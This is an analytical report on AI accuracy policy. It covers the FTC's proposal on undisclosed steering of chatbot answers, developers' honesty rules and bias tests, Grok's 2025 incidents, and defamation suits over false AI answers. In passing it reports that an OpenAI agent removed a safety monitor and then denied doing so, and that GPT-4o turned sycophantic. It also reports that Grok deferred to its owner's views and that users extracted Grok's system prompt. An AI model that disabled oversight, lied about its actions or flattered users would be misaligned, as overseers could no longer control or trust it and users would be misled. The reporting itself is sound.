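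The advertisement is a representation, and the silence about the adjustment is an omission. A reasonable student would be misled, having no reason to suspect that a company would alter a statistic and no way to inspect the training. The adjustment is also material, because a student who knew about it would look the figure up elsewhere. All three elements are present, but small changes to the example can alter the result:

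| Change to the example | Likely result under the proposal |
|---|---|
| The model gets the figure wrong without any training to do so | Not deceptive in itself |
| A clear notice beside the answer explains the adjustment | Probably not deceptive, because the student now knows what to expect |
| The company advertises only "your thinking partner" | Disputed, because the FTC reads a promise of accuracy into such slogans |
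| The model answers 16% and adds an unrequested paragraph about discrimination | Unclear, because the figure is right but the addition may serve an aim the student did not expect |

Sayyed's main legal criticism concerns the third case. The FTC normally treats vague boasts as "puffery", which reasonable people do not take literally. When an advertisement does not clearly make a claim on its face, the agency is supposed to use surveys or similar evidence to show that consumers understood it to make that claim. The proposal instead attributes one implied promise to a whole industry.

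The 90% figure shows that people rely on chatbots, but not that they expect a chatbot to pursue accuracy above every other aim. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law responds by citing surveys in which many Americans say they distrust AI, but these don't settle the question either, because people often don't check sources they distrust. The FTC also has little evidence that companies secretly distort facts. According to Sayyed, it relies on a single news report about remarks by an Anthropic employee.

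### How prominent a disclosure must be

A company can avoid liability by changing what users expect. The FTC suggests a clear and conspicuous notice that a system is "designed to produce outputs that prioritize certain objectives over what users request". A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough. The notice has to be more "persistent and prominent" the further the system's aim departs from what users would otherwise expect. Sayyed considers this consistent with existing law, under which fine print cannot correct a misleading headline.

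In the student's case, a line beside the statistic would probably be enough. Writing a notice for a general chatbot is much harder because the developer has made many choices about tone, caution and sources. Few people would read a full list, but a short statement that the model "balances several aims" is the kind of boilerplate that Steptoe thinks the FTC would reject.

Critics also object that the notice could be compelled speech. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, the government can generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information". A company could state as a fact that it adjusts statistics about women in engineering, but if the FTC required it to announce that it puts ideology before accuracy, it would be adopting the government's description of its values. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU 2026) points out that courts have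 repeatedly rejected rules that made platforms state their views on disputed political topics. To fix this, Sayyed proposes that the FTC promise to accept an accurate factual description.

### The Colorado example

The FTC names only one state AI law, Colorado's. The state's original AI act banned "algorithmic discrimination", but Colorado had already repealed those rules when the FTC published its proposal, according to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, dates the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, to 14 May 2026. The FTC uses the old act's name, but several commenters interpret that name as referring to the new law.

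The FTC objects that Colorado presses companies to avoid output that might lead to "disparate impacts", which occur when a rule that looks neutral disadvantages one group more than others. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three groups that campaign on digital rights, describe a narrower law. From January 2027 it will cover automated systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Developers will have to supply documentation, and businesses using the systems will have to notify the people affected. The law also divides the blame between developers and users when someone sues under existing discrimination law. It excludes systems not intended for such decisions, so a general chatbot's answer to the student would normally fall outside it.

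The FTC's argument fits a tenant-screening tool better. Suppose a landlord buys software that predicts who will miss rent payments, and the developer adjusts it because it rejects too many applicants from one ethnic group. By the FTC's reasoning, the landlord expected the most accurate prediction available and did not get it.

Whether the adjustment makes the tool less accurate depends on what was wrong with it. The ACLU gives the example of a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended more men than women because men applied for jobs more aggressively, although they were no better qualified. Correcting that fault should improve the recommendations. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* also disputes that reducing bias makes systems less accurate. But reducing bias sometimes conflicts with accuracy. A factor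 that helps predict missed payments may also disadvantage one group, and a tool that ignores it will predict slightly less well.

The ACLU adds that choosing a tenant or employee is conduct rather than speech, so anti-discrimination laws can apply to it without restricting truthful statements. It notes that the FTC itself has acted against two tenant-screening companies, RealPage and RentGrow, for supplying inaccurate information.

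### Can the FTC override state laws?

The FTC argues that Section 5 "impliedly" overrides any state law that requires a company to deceive its customers. Federal law can override state law in this way if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do.

Sayyed answers that the FTC's own disclosure rule removes the conflict. The screening company could satisfy both laws by adjusting its tool as Colorado requires and prominently telling landlords about the adjustment. This seems right, and it leaves the FTC with the much smaller claim that obeying a state law does not excuse a company that misleads its customers, which Sayyed accepts.

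A policy statement also has little power to override state laws. In 2008 the Federal Communications Commission tried to enforce principles from one of its policy statements against the internet provider Comcast. An appeals court threw out the order in 2010, holding that policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority". Executive Order 14365 separately called for legislation to override state AI laws, which would be largely unnecessary if the FTC could override them alone.

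The proposal could still affect companies before any court rules. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law fears that companies will comply less fully with civil rights laws to reduce the risk of a federal case.

### Who would decide what is accurate?

Critics argue that no unsteered model exists to serve as a baseline, a point summed up in the title of ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026). The FTC partly concedes this. It accepts that AI systems often pursue several objectives at once and that users often expect this, and it admits in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw".

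But the missing baseline matters less than the critics suggest. In the student's case, the official statistics are enough to show that 30% is wrong, without an unsteered model for comparison. The proposal runs into difficulty when there is no agreed reference or no correct answer. Sayyed mentions requests for marriage advice or a persuasive essay, to which a well-designed system could give many defensible responses.

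The FTC could reply that it would only compare what a company promised with what it built. That works if a company says its chatbot consults a particular medical database, because an investigator can check whether it does. But if the company promises accuracy in general, the FTC has to decide which answers are accurate before it can show that the company broke its promise.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation give an example of official sources disagreeing. A World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 studies and five meta-analyses and concluded that vaccines do not cause autism, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now calls that statement "not an evidence-based claim". If the FTC relied on the CDC, it could treat a model trained to give the scientifically supported answer as steered.

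The FTC's examples of bad steering add to the concern because, as Sayyed observes, they all run in one political direction, towards "equity", "historical injustices" and "left-wing ideology". The proposal resembles Trump's earlier purchasing order in this respect but applies to the whole market. A future commission could use the same theory against opposite targets, for example by accusing a company of suppressing accuracy about climate change. The FTC could reduce this risk by applying the same rule to every undisclosed aim, as Sayyed recommends, but the commissioners would still decide which companies to pursue.

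### What Moody and Alvarez decided

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned state laws limiting how social media platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that a government may not interfere with private speech to correct what it considers an unbalanced mix of views. Critics of the FTC's proposal argue that developers make similar choices when they decide how a model should answer. The ACLU points to OpenAI's published rules for ChatGPT, which cover matters such as extremist content and the use of reliable sources.

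The Court has not decided whether this reasoning extends to AI models. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett left open whether a person with free-speech rights has made the choice when a platform leaves it to a language model. That doubt is weakest when a developer has deliberately trained a model to take a position. The FTC's proposal therefore targets the decisions that most resemble an editor's and exempts accidental errors, which nobody chose to express.

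In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court sided with a man who had lied about receiving the Medal of Honor and struck down the law that made such lies a crime. The lead opinion warned that the government would have "a broad censorial power" if its interest in truthful discourse were enough to justify restricting speech. On that view, Congress could not simply ban chatbots from giving false answers.

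But *Alvarez* left the government free to punish fraud. Sayyed notes that the Court again listed fraud among the traditional exceptions in March 2026, in *Chiles v. Salazar*, a case about counselling. The company in the student's case would have little protection, because it won customers with a specific claim about its product that it knew was false. A company that promised only a "thinking partner" could argue much more plausibly that the FTC was punishing it for the views its model expressed.

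### Pressure without a court case

Companies may retrain their models to avoid a dispute over anything the FTC might call ideological, even though the statement would not bind them. FTC investigations are expensive, and the agency's AI cases often end in settlements, so courts rarely test its theories. NewsGuard's dispute with the agency shows that a company can lose a lot before anyone proves wrongdoing.

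Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation also expect selective enforcement. In 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and later praised Elon Musk to an implausible degree. The groups write that the FTC never investigated either incident, although both look like the kind of steering the agency now condemns. Meanwhile, Trump has called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology.

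These examples do not prove that the FTC would enforce the policy unfairly. Both Grok incidents came before the proposal, and the three groups mostly cite the conduct of other parts of the government. But the president who ordered the policy has also publicly attacked one AI company, so that company's rivals and users have grounds to doubt a verdict against it.

The courts offer some protection. In 1963 the Supreme Court held in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* that a commission's non-binding notices could amount to censorship when officials backed them with threats. AI companies could use that precedent if they were willing to sue. Users would face the same difficulty as the social media users in *Murthy v. Missouri*, who could not connect officials' pressure to particular deletions. A bill introduced by Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, would allow lawsuits against federal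 officials who coerce AI providers into adding, changing or removing generated speech.

### Common ground and alternatives

Supporters start from the fact that users cannot see how a company has shaped an answer. One of the more favourable comments, *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), comes from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank. FDD calls the proposal an important step but wants it to go further. It wants companies to tell users when an answer relies heavily on media controlled by hostile governments, and wants records of companies' main data sources to count as evidence for their accuracy claims. FDD argues that this disclosure would not require anyone to decide whether the source was telling the truth, although someone would have to decide which governments count as hostile.

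Critics and supporters agree that the FTC can police specific, checkable claims. The agency has already acted against DoNotPay over its claim that a chatbot could replace a lawyer, and against Workado over the claimed accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text. An investigator can run such a detector on texts of known origin and compare its accuracy with the advertised figure. The ACLU, Sayyed and the three digital rights groups support this kind of enforcement.

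They differ more over what else to do. In the R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), the think tank shares the FTC's worry about a patchwork of state laws but opposes "algorithmic speech policing" by the federal government. It wants Congress to set a national framework. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation suggest three kinds of factual disclosure that might survive a free-speech challenge: system prompts, benchmark results, and "model cards", which are short technical summaries comparable to nutrition labels. The student's altered statistic shows what each approach could catch:

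| Alternative | Would it expose the altered statistic? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce specific advertising claims | Yes, if the company had promised accurate statistics | Companies can switch to vaguer slogans |
| Publish system prompts | Only if the instruction was in the prompt | Changes made in post-training stay hidden |
| Require standard model cards | Only if the card had to describe the adjustment | Companies now fill them in unevenly |
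| Publish benchmark results | Only if the test included similar questions | Many benchmarks do not measure what they are supposed to |
| Label answers based on hostile state media | No, because the developer made the change | Someone has to draw up the list of sources |

System prompts are the easiest to disclose because the text already exists and the developer does not have to describe its own motives. The three groups cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about system prompts. But a developer that wanted to hide a change could make it in post-training instead, so outsiders would also need to test the model's answers.

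Sayyed suggests that before adopting any final policy, the FTC could use its power under Section 6(b) of the same Act to demand information from companies for a study. The agency could then find out what companies promise, what consumers expect and whether secret steering happens, all of which the proposal mostly assumes.

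## AI companies' own rules on honesty

The FTC's proposal would hold AI companies to what they have led users to expect. The most detailed statements of what to expect are documents the companies wrote themselves: OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and the system prompts that xAI (now SpaceXAI) publishes for Grok. Microsoft added a rulebook in September 2026, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). Each company trains its model, writes the rules, tests the model against them and decides what to do about complaints.

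### What the rules require

OpenAI last rewrote the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It now has five main values, including honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An August update had already clarified how a model should handle questions that rest on false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). NewsGuard's leading questions also test how models handle such premises.

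Truthfulness is a default in OpenAI's Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that an explicit instruction can override this default, but hints about what the user would like to hear cannot. A user can ask for an essay arguing that the Moon landings were faked, but ChatGPT should not agree that they were faked just because the user seems to believe it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October text with the previous version and found that this rule had not changed.

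OpenAI also promises never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise objectivity. That promise does not mention post-training.

Anthropic's rule is stricter than OpenAI's. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Claude should basically never lie or create a false impression through selective framing. It also bans white lies, whereas OpenAI rules out white lies that amount to flattery and work against the user's interests. Anthropic's rule covers only sincere statements, so Claude can still write a one-sided essay or play a character. A business that builds a product on Claude can give it a persona but cannot switch off the honesty rules. Even so, Anthropic does not include honesty in its short list of absolute prohibitions.

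xAI's published instructions are much shorter and do not define lying. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* describes the May 2025 version, which told Grok to be "extremely skeptical". It also told Grok not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or the media.

On contested political questions, OpenAI's models may take a side when a user asks but should otherwise be objective. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should give balanced information and generally keep its own opinions on divisive issues to itself. It should also avoid false balance, so it should plainly say that the Earth is round. In July 2025 xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

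Unlike Facebook, which deferred to health agencies, none of the three companies gives an official body the last word on scientific facts. The 2025 version of the Model Spec called for the best evidence from the most reliable sources, and Anthropic wants Claude to be willing to disagree with experts. This should make the models quicker to drop an official view that turns out to be wrong, but it also lets the developer's training largely determine which sources a model treats as reliable. Sometimes the developer chooses sources more directly. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI began offering healthcare versions of its models in November 2026 that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence. Whoever decides what goes into that index has a large influence on the models' answers.

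Nobody outside the companies has to approve a change to these rules. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. At xAI in 2025, a single employee could apparently change Grok's instructions without asking anyone. Anthropic thanks outside reviewers and lists several Claude models among its constitution's authors, but Mowshowitz writes in *Claude's Constitutional Structure* that the two lead authors, Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, drove the project. Anthropic also acknowledges that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution.

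### How a document changes a model's answers

Anthropic trains Claude on the constitution itself. Claude also uses the text to write practice conversations and rank possible answers, and Anthropic uses the results in further training. A model can memorise much of the document through this training. In late 2025 Richard Weiss, who had no inside access, got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long text about its values. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that Askell soon confirmed that Anthropic had used the text in training. The version Anthropic published in January 2026 is more than ten times as long as Opus 4.5's published system prompt.

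OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people to read, and uses several methods to train models to follow it. In one of them, deliberative alignment, OpenAI first gives a model the relevant rules and has it answer questions. A second model selects the answers that follow the rules. OpenAI then trains the first model on those answers without showing it the rules, so that it learns to recall and apply them by itself. Finally, OpenAI rewards that model for further answers that comply.

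OpenAI calls this an incomplete solution, because a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in an unfamiliar situation. The company also writes the Spec up to about three months ahead of how its current models behave. When it published the October revision, it admitted that its models did not yet fully follow the new version. Constantin notes that a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. The denial was a lie unless the agent had lost track of its own actions.

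Even a simple improvement may not reach every user at once. On the day OpenAI published the new Spec, it made GPT-6 flatter users less on its free and cheapest plans. The main GPT-6 model on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans stayed the same, according to Releasebot.

Changing a system prompt requires no retraining, so it is the fastest way to fix a model or to bias it.

A company also may not train its models on the text it publishes. Commenters on *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier essay by Mowshowitz, suggested that a company could keep its real rules secret or use different ones internally. Weiss's discovery shows that outsiders can sometimes recover a training document, but failing to find one would be weak evidence that none exists.

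### The companies' own tests

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests whether its models follow the Model Spec, using 596 short conversations that cover 225 of its requirements. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Spec, the conversation and a note on what would count as compliance. It scores each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median score is at least 6.

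GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%. Two later models scored 84% and 87%, so newer models did not always do better. OpenAI has since released several more generations.

Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test gives a trivial formatting rule the same weight as a dangerous falsehood. The test also leaves out users who try to trick the model. The researchers compared the grading notes with human judgements, which should catch many grading errors. But the test measures whether a model follows OpenAI's rules, so a model that followed a mistaken rule would pass.

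OpenAI published a test of political bias in October 2025. The test used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. A grading model checked the answers for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own or covering only one side. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers showed political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure does not measure how often political answers are biased.

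Anthropic's test, published a month later, used the prompt pairs that the US budget office now suggests to vendors. One pair, for example, asked why the Democratic or the Republican approach to health care is better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 1,350 pairs on 150 topics for whether the two answers were equally thorough and willing. These are the shares of pairs it judged even-handed:

| Model | Developer | Even-handed pairs |
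|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 66% |

Anthropic used its own model as the grader but did not rank itself first, and it published the questions and method so that others could repeat the test. The test focused on American politics and did not check facts. Such tests can miss serious problems, since Grok scored high even though xAI repeatedly had to explain Grok's outrageous statements that year.

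### Grok and its owner

Elon Musk controls both Grok's developer and X, where Grok answers users in public. The table lists five incidents from 2025.

| What Grok did | What had changed | How outsiders noticed | Explanation from xAI or Musk | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: followed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | The system prompt | Users got Grok to show its instructions | An employee acted without approval | Soon after users complained |
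| May: brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | The prompt for Grok's replies on X | Users saw the replies | An "unauthorized" change | About a day |
| July: praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks | An update to the software behind its replies on X | Users saw the replies | Old instructions made Grok echo extremist posts | 16 hours |
| July: searched for Musk's opinions before answering | The release of a new model, Grok 4 | Users read the searches that Grok displayed | Grok inferred that it should agree with its company | About six days |
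| November: called Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James | Unclear | Users shared the answers | Users had manipulated Grok | Not disclosed |

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, review every change to them and monitor the answers around the clock. Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler. On 12 July xAI apologised and quoted some of the instructions it blamed, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison noticed that this line was missing from the published prompt history, so the published prompts were not a complete record of what Grok was following. xAI was updating the public copies by hand, which Willison called inadequate.

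The searches for Musk's opinions had a different cause. When asked to say in one word whether it supported Israel or the Palestinians, Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel". Willison reproduced this and found no instruction to do so in the system prompt. xAI later said Grok had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinions, and so had looked for those of xAI or Musk. The company added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. If xAI's account is right, a model can favour its owner's views without anyone instructing it to, and a rule that bans only deliberate steering would not cover this.

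No public evidence shows that Musk ordered the February and May changes to Grok. They suited his interests or views, but xAI blamed employees for them. Grok's praise of Hitler in July embarrassed the company and was probably unintended.

Better evidence of owner control comes from the same month. On 10 July, when a user asked Grok about the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Grok's answer was polarisation fuelled by misinformation. Musk apologised for this "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, Grok's answer was low birth rates, one of Musk's regular concerns. The New York Times then put 41 political questions to Grok using its instructions from different dates. Between May and 11 July, the answers to more than half the questions moved to the right, while the answers to about a third, mostly on social issues, moved to the left. Musk could therefore change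 particular answers overnight but had less control over Grok's politics as a whole.

People discovered most of these problems because Grok replies in public on X and sometimes shows its searches. The problems would have been easier to miss in private chats.

### Grokipedia

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia generated by Grok, which Musk presented as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. It opened with about 885,000 articles, many of them closely based on Wikipedia's. Readers can suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects. On Wikipedia, volunteers argue about corrections in public and can overrule each other.

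Soon after Grokipedia launched, Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech analysed its sources and found 42 citations of Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, and 34 of Infowars, a site known for conspiracy theories. These citations are a tiny part of an encyclopedia with hundreds of thousands of articles, and citing a source does not mean endorsing it. But Wikipedia's editors have agreed to bar or severely restrict such sources, while Grokipedia has no independent editors who could do so.

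An encyclopedia can also spread its owner's choices to other companies' models. In January 2026 The Guardian asked GPT-5.2 more than a dozen questions, and its answers cited Grokipedia nine times. So a user who chose ChatGPT over Grok could still get an answer based on Grok's account.

### Public consultation

Companies have asked the public about their rules, with modest results. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. The public's rules and Anthropic's own overlapped by roughly half. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's version. It showed less social bias than a comparable model trained on the company's rules and performed about as well on general tests. The company then added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the rules for its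 commercial models.

OpenAI consulted more than 1,000 users in a pilot study before revising its Model Spec in February 2025, according to McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*. Later that year, it asked another group of more than 1,000 people to rank possible answers to difficult questions. Their rankings mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they differed, OpenAI adopted some changes and declined others. In October 2026, it again asked the public where they disagreed with the new text.

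In June 2025, Musk asked X users to reply with "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true, for use in training Grok. The people most likely to answer were his own followers, and xAI did not say how it would check their replies.

A company can learn from a representative sample how cautious people want a chatbot to be, or when they think it should give an opinion, but not whether a drug dose is correct. In all of these consultations, the company chose the questions and decided which results to use, so a consultation could improve the rules without limiting the company's power over them.

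### The arguments for and against company rules

Companies can correct mistakes much faster than courts. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. By contrast, the Singapore Democratic Party waited almost 22 months for a court to correct part of a minister's order. Developers also know more about their models than anyone else. When Grok went wrong, outsiders could see its answers, but only xAI could identify the line of code that had caused them and change it.

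But that speed depends on the company agreeing that it has made a mistake. Musk also quickly replaced the answer about Western civilisation, which was open to debate, with one he preferred.

The GPT-4o case also illustrates the commercial motive. People often enjoy hearing that they are right, so a company that wants them to come back has a reason to let its model agree with them. OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users had liked the update in early trials, but some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

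Supporters of company rules also point to competition. If several companies write different rules, one company's mistake need not spread to the others, and users who distrust Grok can ask Claude. This is an advantage over a single set of official answers, particularly on questions such as the origin of Covid-19, where the official view was premature. People can also compare models and notice when one gives a strange answer.

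Competition is a weaker safeguard against errors that users like or cannot see. Someone who gets a false but welcome answer has no reason to switch models. There are also only a few leading developers, so a handful of executives can influence what more than a billion people read.

The biggest gap is that users cannot appeal to an outside body. Some developers let independent evaluators work inside their laboratories, but these evaluators do not rule on users' complaints. People harmed by a false answer can sue, and some companies have changed their models after lawsuits, but few users will go to court over a wrong date or a slanted summary. If Meta removes a Facebook post in the EU, the person who posted it can demand reasons and take the dispute to a certified outside body. A user who thinks ChatGPT, Claude or Grok has a fact wrong can report the answer, but under the company's rules, only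 the company decides whether the answer was false, and it does not have to explain its decision.

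## Courts: judging one false statement at a time

Someone whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal can sue the company that built it. The person suing has a strong reason to prove the error and can demand documents from the company, which can respond with its own evidence. An independent judge then explains the decision in public, and the loser can usually appeal. The BMJ had no such hearing when a fact-checker labelled its article, and in Singapore a court hears a dispute only after a minister has ordered a correction.

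The table lists eight cases about false answers. Several involve AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's search engine generates above its ordinary results.

| Case | False or disputed answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Jake Moffatt v. Air Canada (British Columbia) | A customer could claim a bereavement discount after flying | Moffatt won in February 2024 |
| Mark Walters v. OpenAI (Georgia) | A lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
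| Wolf River Electric v. Google (Minnesota) | The state had sued the company over its sales practices | Filed in March 2025 and later moved to federal court |
| Robby Starbuck v. Meta (Delaware) | Starbuck took part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol | Settled in August 2025 |
| Robby Starbuck v. Google (Delaware) | Starbuck had committed sexual assault and other crimes | Judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2026 |
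| James Keene v. Google (Illinois) | Keene was serving a life sentence for murder | Judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026 |
| Campact v. xAI (Hamburg) | The campaign group relied heavily on federal money | Injunction in September 2025 |
| Two publishers v. Google (Munich) | The publishers ran subscription scams | Injunction in May 2026, which Google said it would appeal |

### Proving that someone else saw the answer

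All of these cases except Moffatt's concern damage to reputation, and the American ones are defamation claims. According to the Delaware Superior Court in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a claimant in Delaware must show that the statement was defamatory, reached a third party, referred to the claimant, and caused injury, and that the third party would understand it as damaging. American claimants must also show that the defendant was at fault.

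Proving that a statement reached a third party is easy for a newspaper article but much harder for a chatbot's answer, which usually only one person sees. Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, relied partly on answers from Google's AI, which he alleged included an admission that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe an AI he called unreliable.

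Judge Meghan Adams let the allegation stand because a claim in Delaware only has to be possible at that stage. A model's account of its own history is poor evidence, but Starbuck should get access to Google's records in the next stage of the case.

### Who is speaking

In Munich, Google argued that AI Overviews only display other people's information. German courts have long treated search engines as indirectly liable for what they show (Vetrugno, 2026). Google claimed that it therefore had no duty to act until someone alerted it to an obvious violation.

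LG München I (2026), a regional court, held Google directly liable instead. Google's AI summaries had confused the two publishers with unrelated companies that had a bad reputation. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the judges reasoned that the summaries use their own words, that they contained claims found in none of the sources, and that victims would otherwise have no remedy. The EU's exemptions for companies that host other people's content therefore did not apply.

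LG Hamburg (2025) reached a similar result for Grok, which had listed Campact among organisations that depend on state funding. The judges held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own because it ran the account on which Grok posted.

In November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, rejected that argument and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

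Section 230 of the Communications Act may give American companies a further defence, because it protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided. A chatbot composes its own sentences, so the protection is a poor fit, although a company could argue that an answer copied closely from a web page is still the page author's information. Starbuck's case has not tested this defence, because Google did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the court to dismiss the case. Google also accepted, for the sake of argument, that an AI's output can be defamatory.

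Even a company that qualifies for Section 230 protection may now have to defend a lawsuit for longer. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that the law is a defence against liability and does not prevent a lawsuit. Techdirt called the ruling a huge loss because the law's main value had been to end bad cases early.

### What counts as fault

In defamation cases, courts consider what a writer or editor knew, or should have checked, before publishing. Nobody at OpenAI saw ChatGPT's answer about Walters before it appeared.

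Walters is a radio host who supports gun rights. In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit brought by a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT invented a version in which the founder accused Walters, who had nothing to do with the case, of embezzling the foundation's money.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make things up. Judge Tracie Cason disagreed, as law professor Eric Goldman recounts in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025). Under Walters's theory, a developer would be liable for its model's mistakes no matter how careful it had been. Walters needed to show what a reasonable developer would have done and that OpenAI had done less, but he offered no evidence of either.

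This is a sensible rule, but it needs a standard of care that nobody has written yet. Goldman points out that OpenAI largely sets the industry practice that judges might look to. The paper *Truthful AI* proposes a standard called "negligent falsehood".

Under a Supreme Court rule, public figures must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. When the defendant is a company, the claimant has to prove this about the people responsible for the publication. Cason found that OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors, which its expert called industry-leading, ruled out malice.

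A complaint sent before the false answer appears could change that. Starbuck says he wrote to Google's lawyers on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 statements he is suing over date from after the second letter. Adams accepted that Google's failure to act could be evidence of malice if the letters identified the falsehoods and reached the right people. Keene's amended complaint alleges that Google kept making false claims about him long after he had told the company they were wrong, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

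Adams has not decided that Google defamed anyone. Walters's case also survived an early attempt to dismiss it, the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) reported, but he lost 16 months later.

### Whether a warning is enough

Most chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes, and Cason gave this notice a lot of weight. Riehl had seen it, knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and found out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Cason concluded that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact.

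Google wants to extend this reasoning to all users. In Keene's case, it argued that, given the disclaimers, ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). In Starbuck's case, Adams postponed the question because she did not know which warnings users had seen. She added that Delaware law does not require the reader to have believed the statement.

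The German judges were less receptive. In Hamburg, they noted that Grok described its statements as based on facts, so users would give them particular weight. Google told the Munich court that people could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reports in Deutsche Welle that the judges replied that the summary made sense by itself and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable.

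The German view is closer to how people use these products. Users can't identify a wrong answer from a notice that applies equally to every answer. Wolf River, a solar panel installer, says customers cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit with Minnesota's attorney general, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. No such lawsuit existed. If Wolf River can prove this, it will have shown that customers believed the answer and that it lost money as a result, whereas Walters admitted he had no financial loss. Goldman observes that this kind of lawsuit would have no future if general warnings were always a defence.

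### What Starbuck obtained from Meta

Parties who settle can agree to terms a judge would never order. Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 over its chatbot's false statement that he had joined the attack on the Capitol. When they settled that August, he became an adviser to Meta on reducing political bias and factual errors in its AI.

His complaint was about a factual error, and a court could have awarded him money for it. The settlement also gave him access to the people who decide how Meta's models handle politics, a subject he campaigns on professionally. Nobody who disagrees with him took part in the negotiations, and no judge had to explain why this was a suitable remedy. Other activists could reasonably conclude that suing over one bad answer is a way to influence many other answers, and a company may find an advisory post cheaper than a trial.

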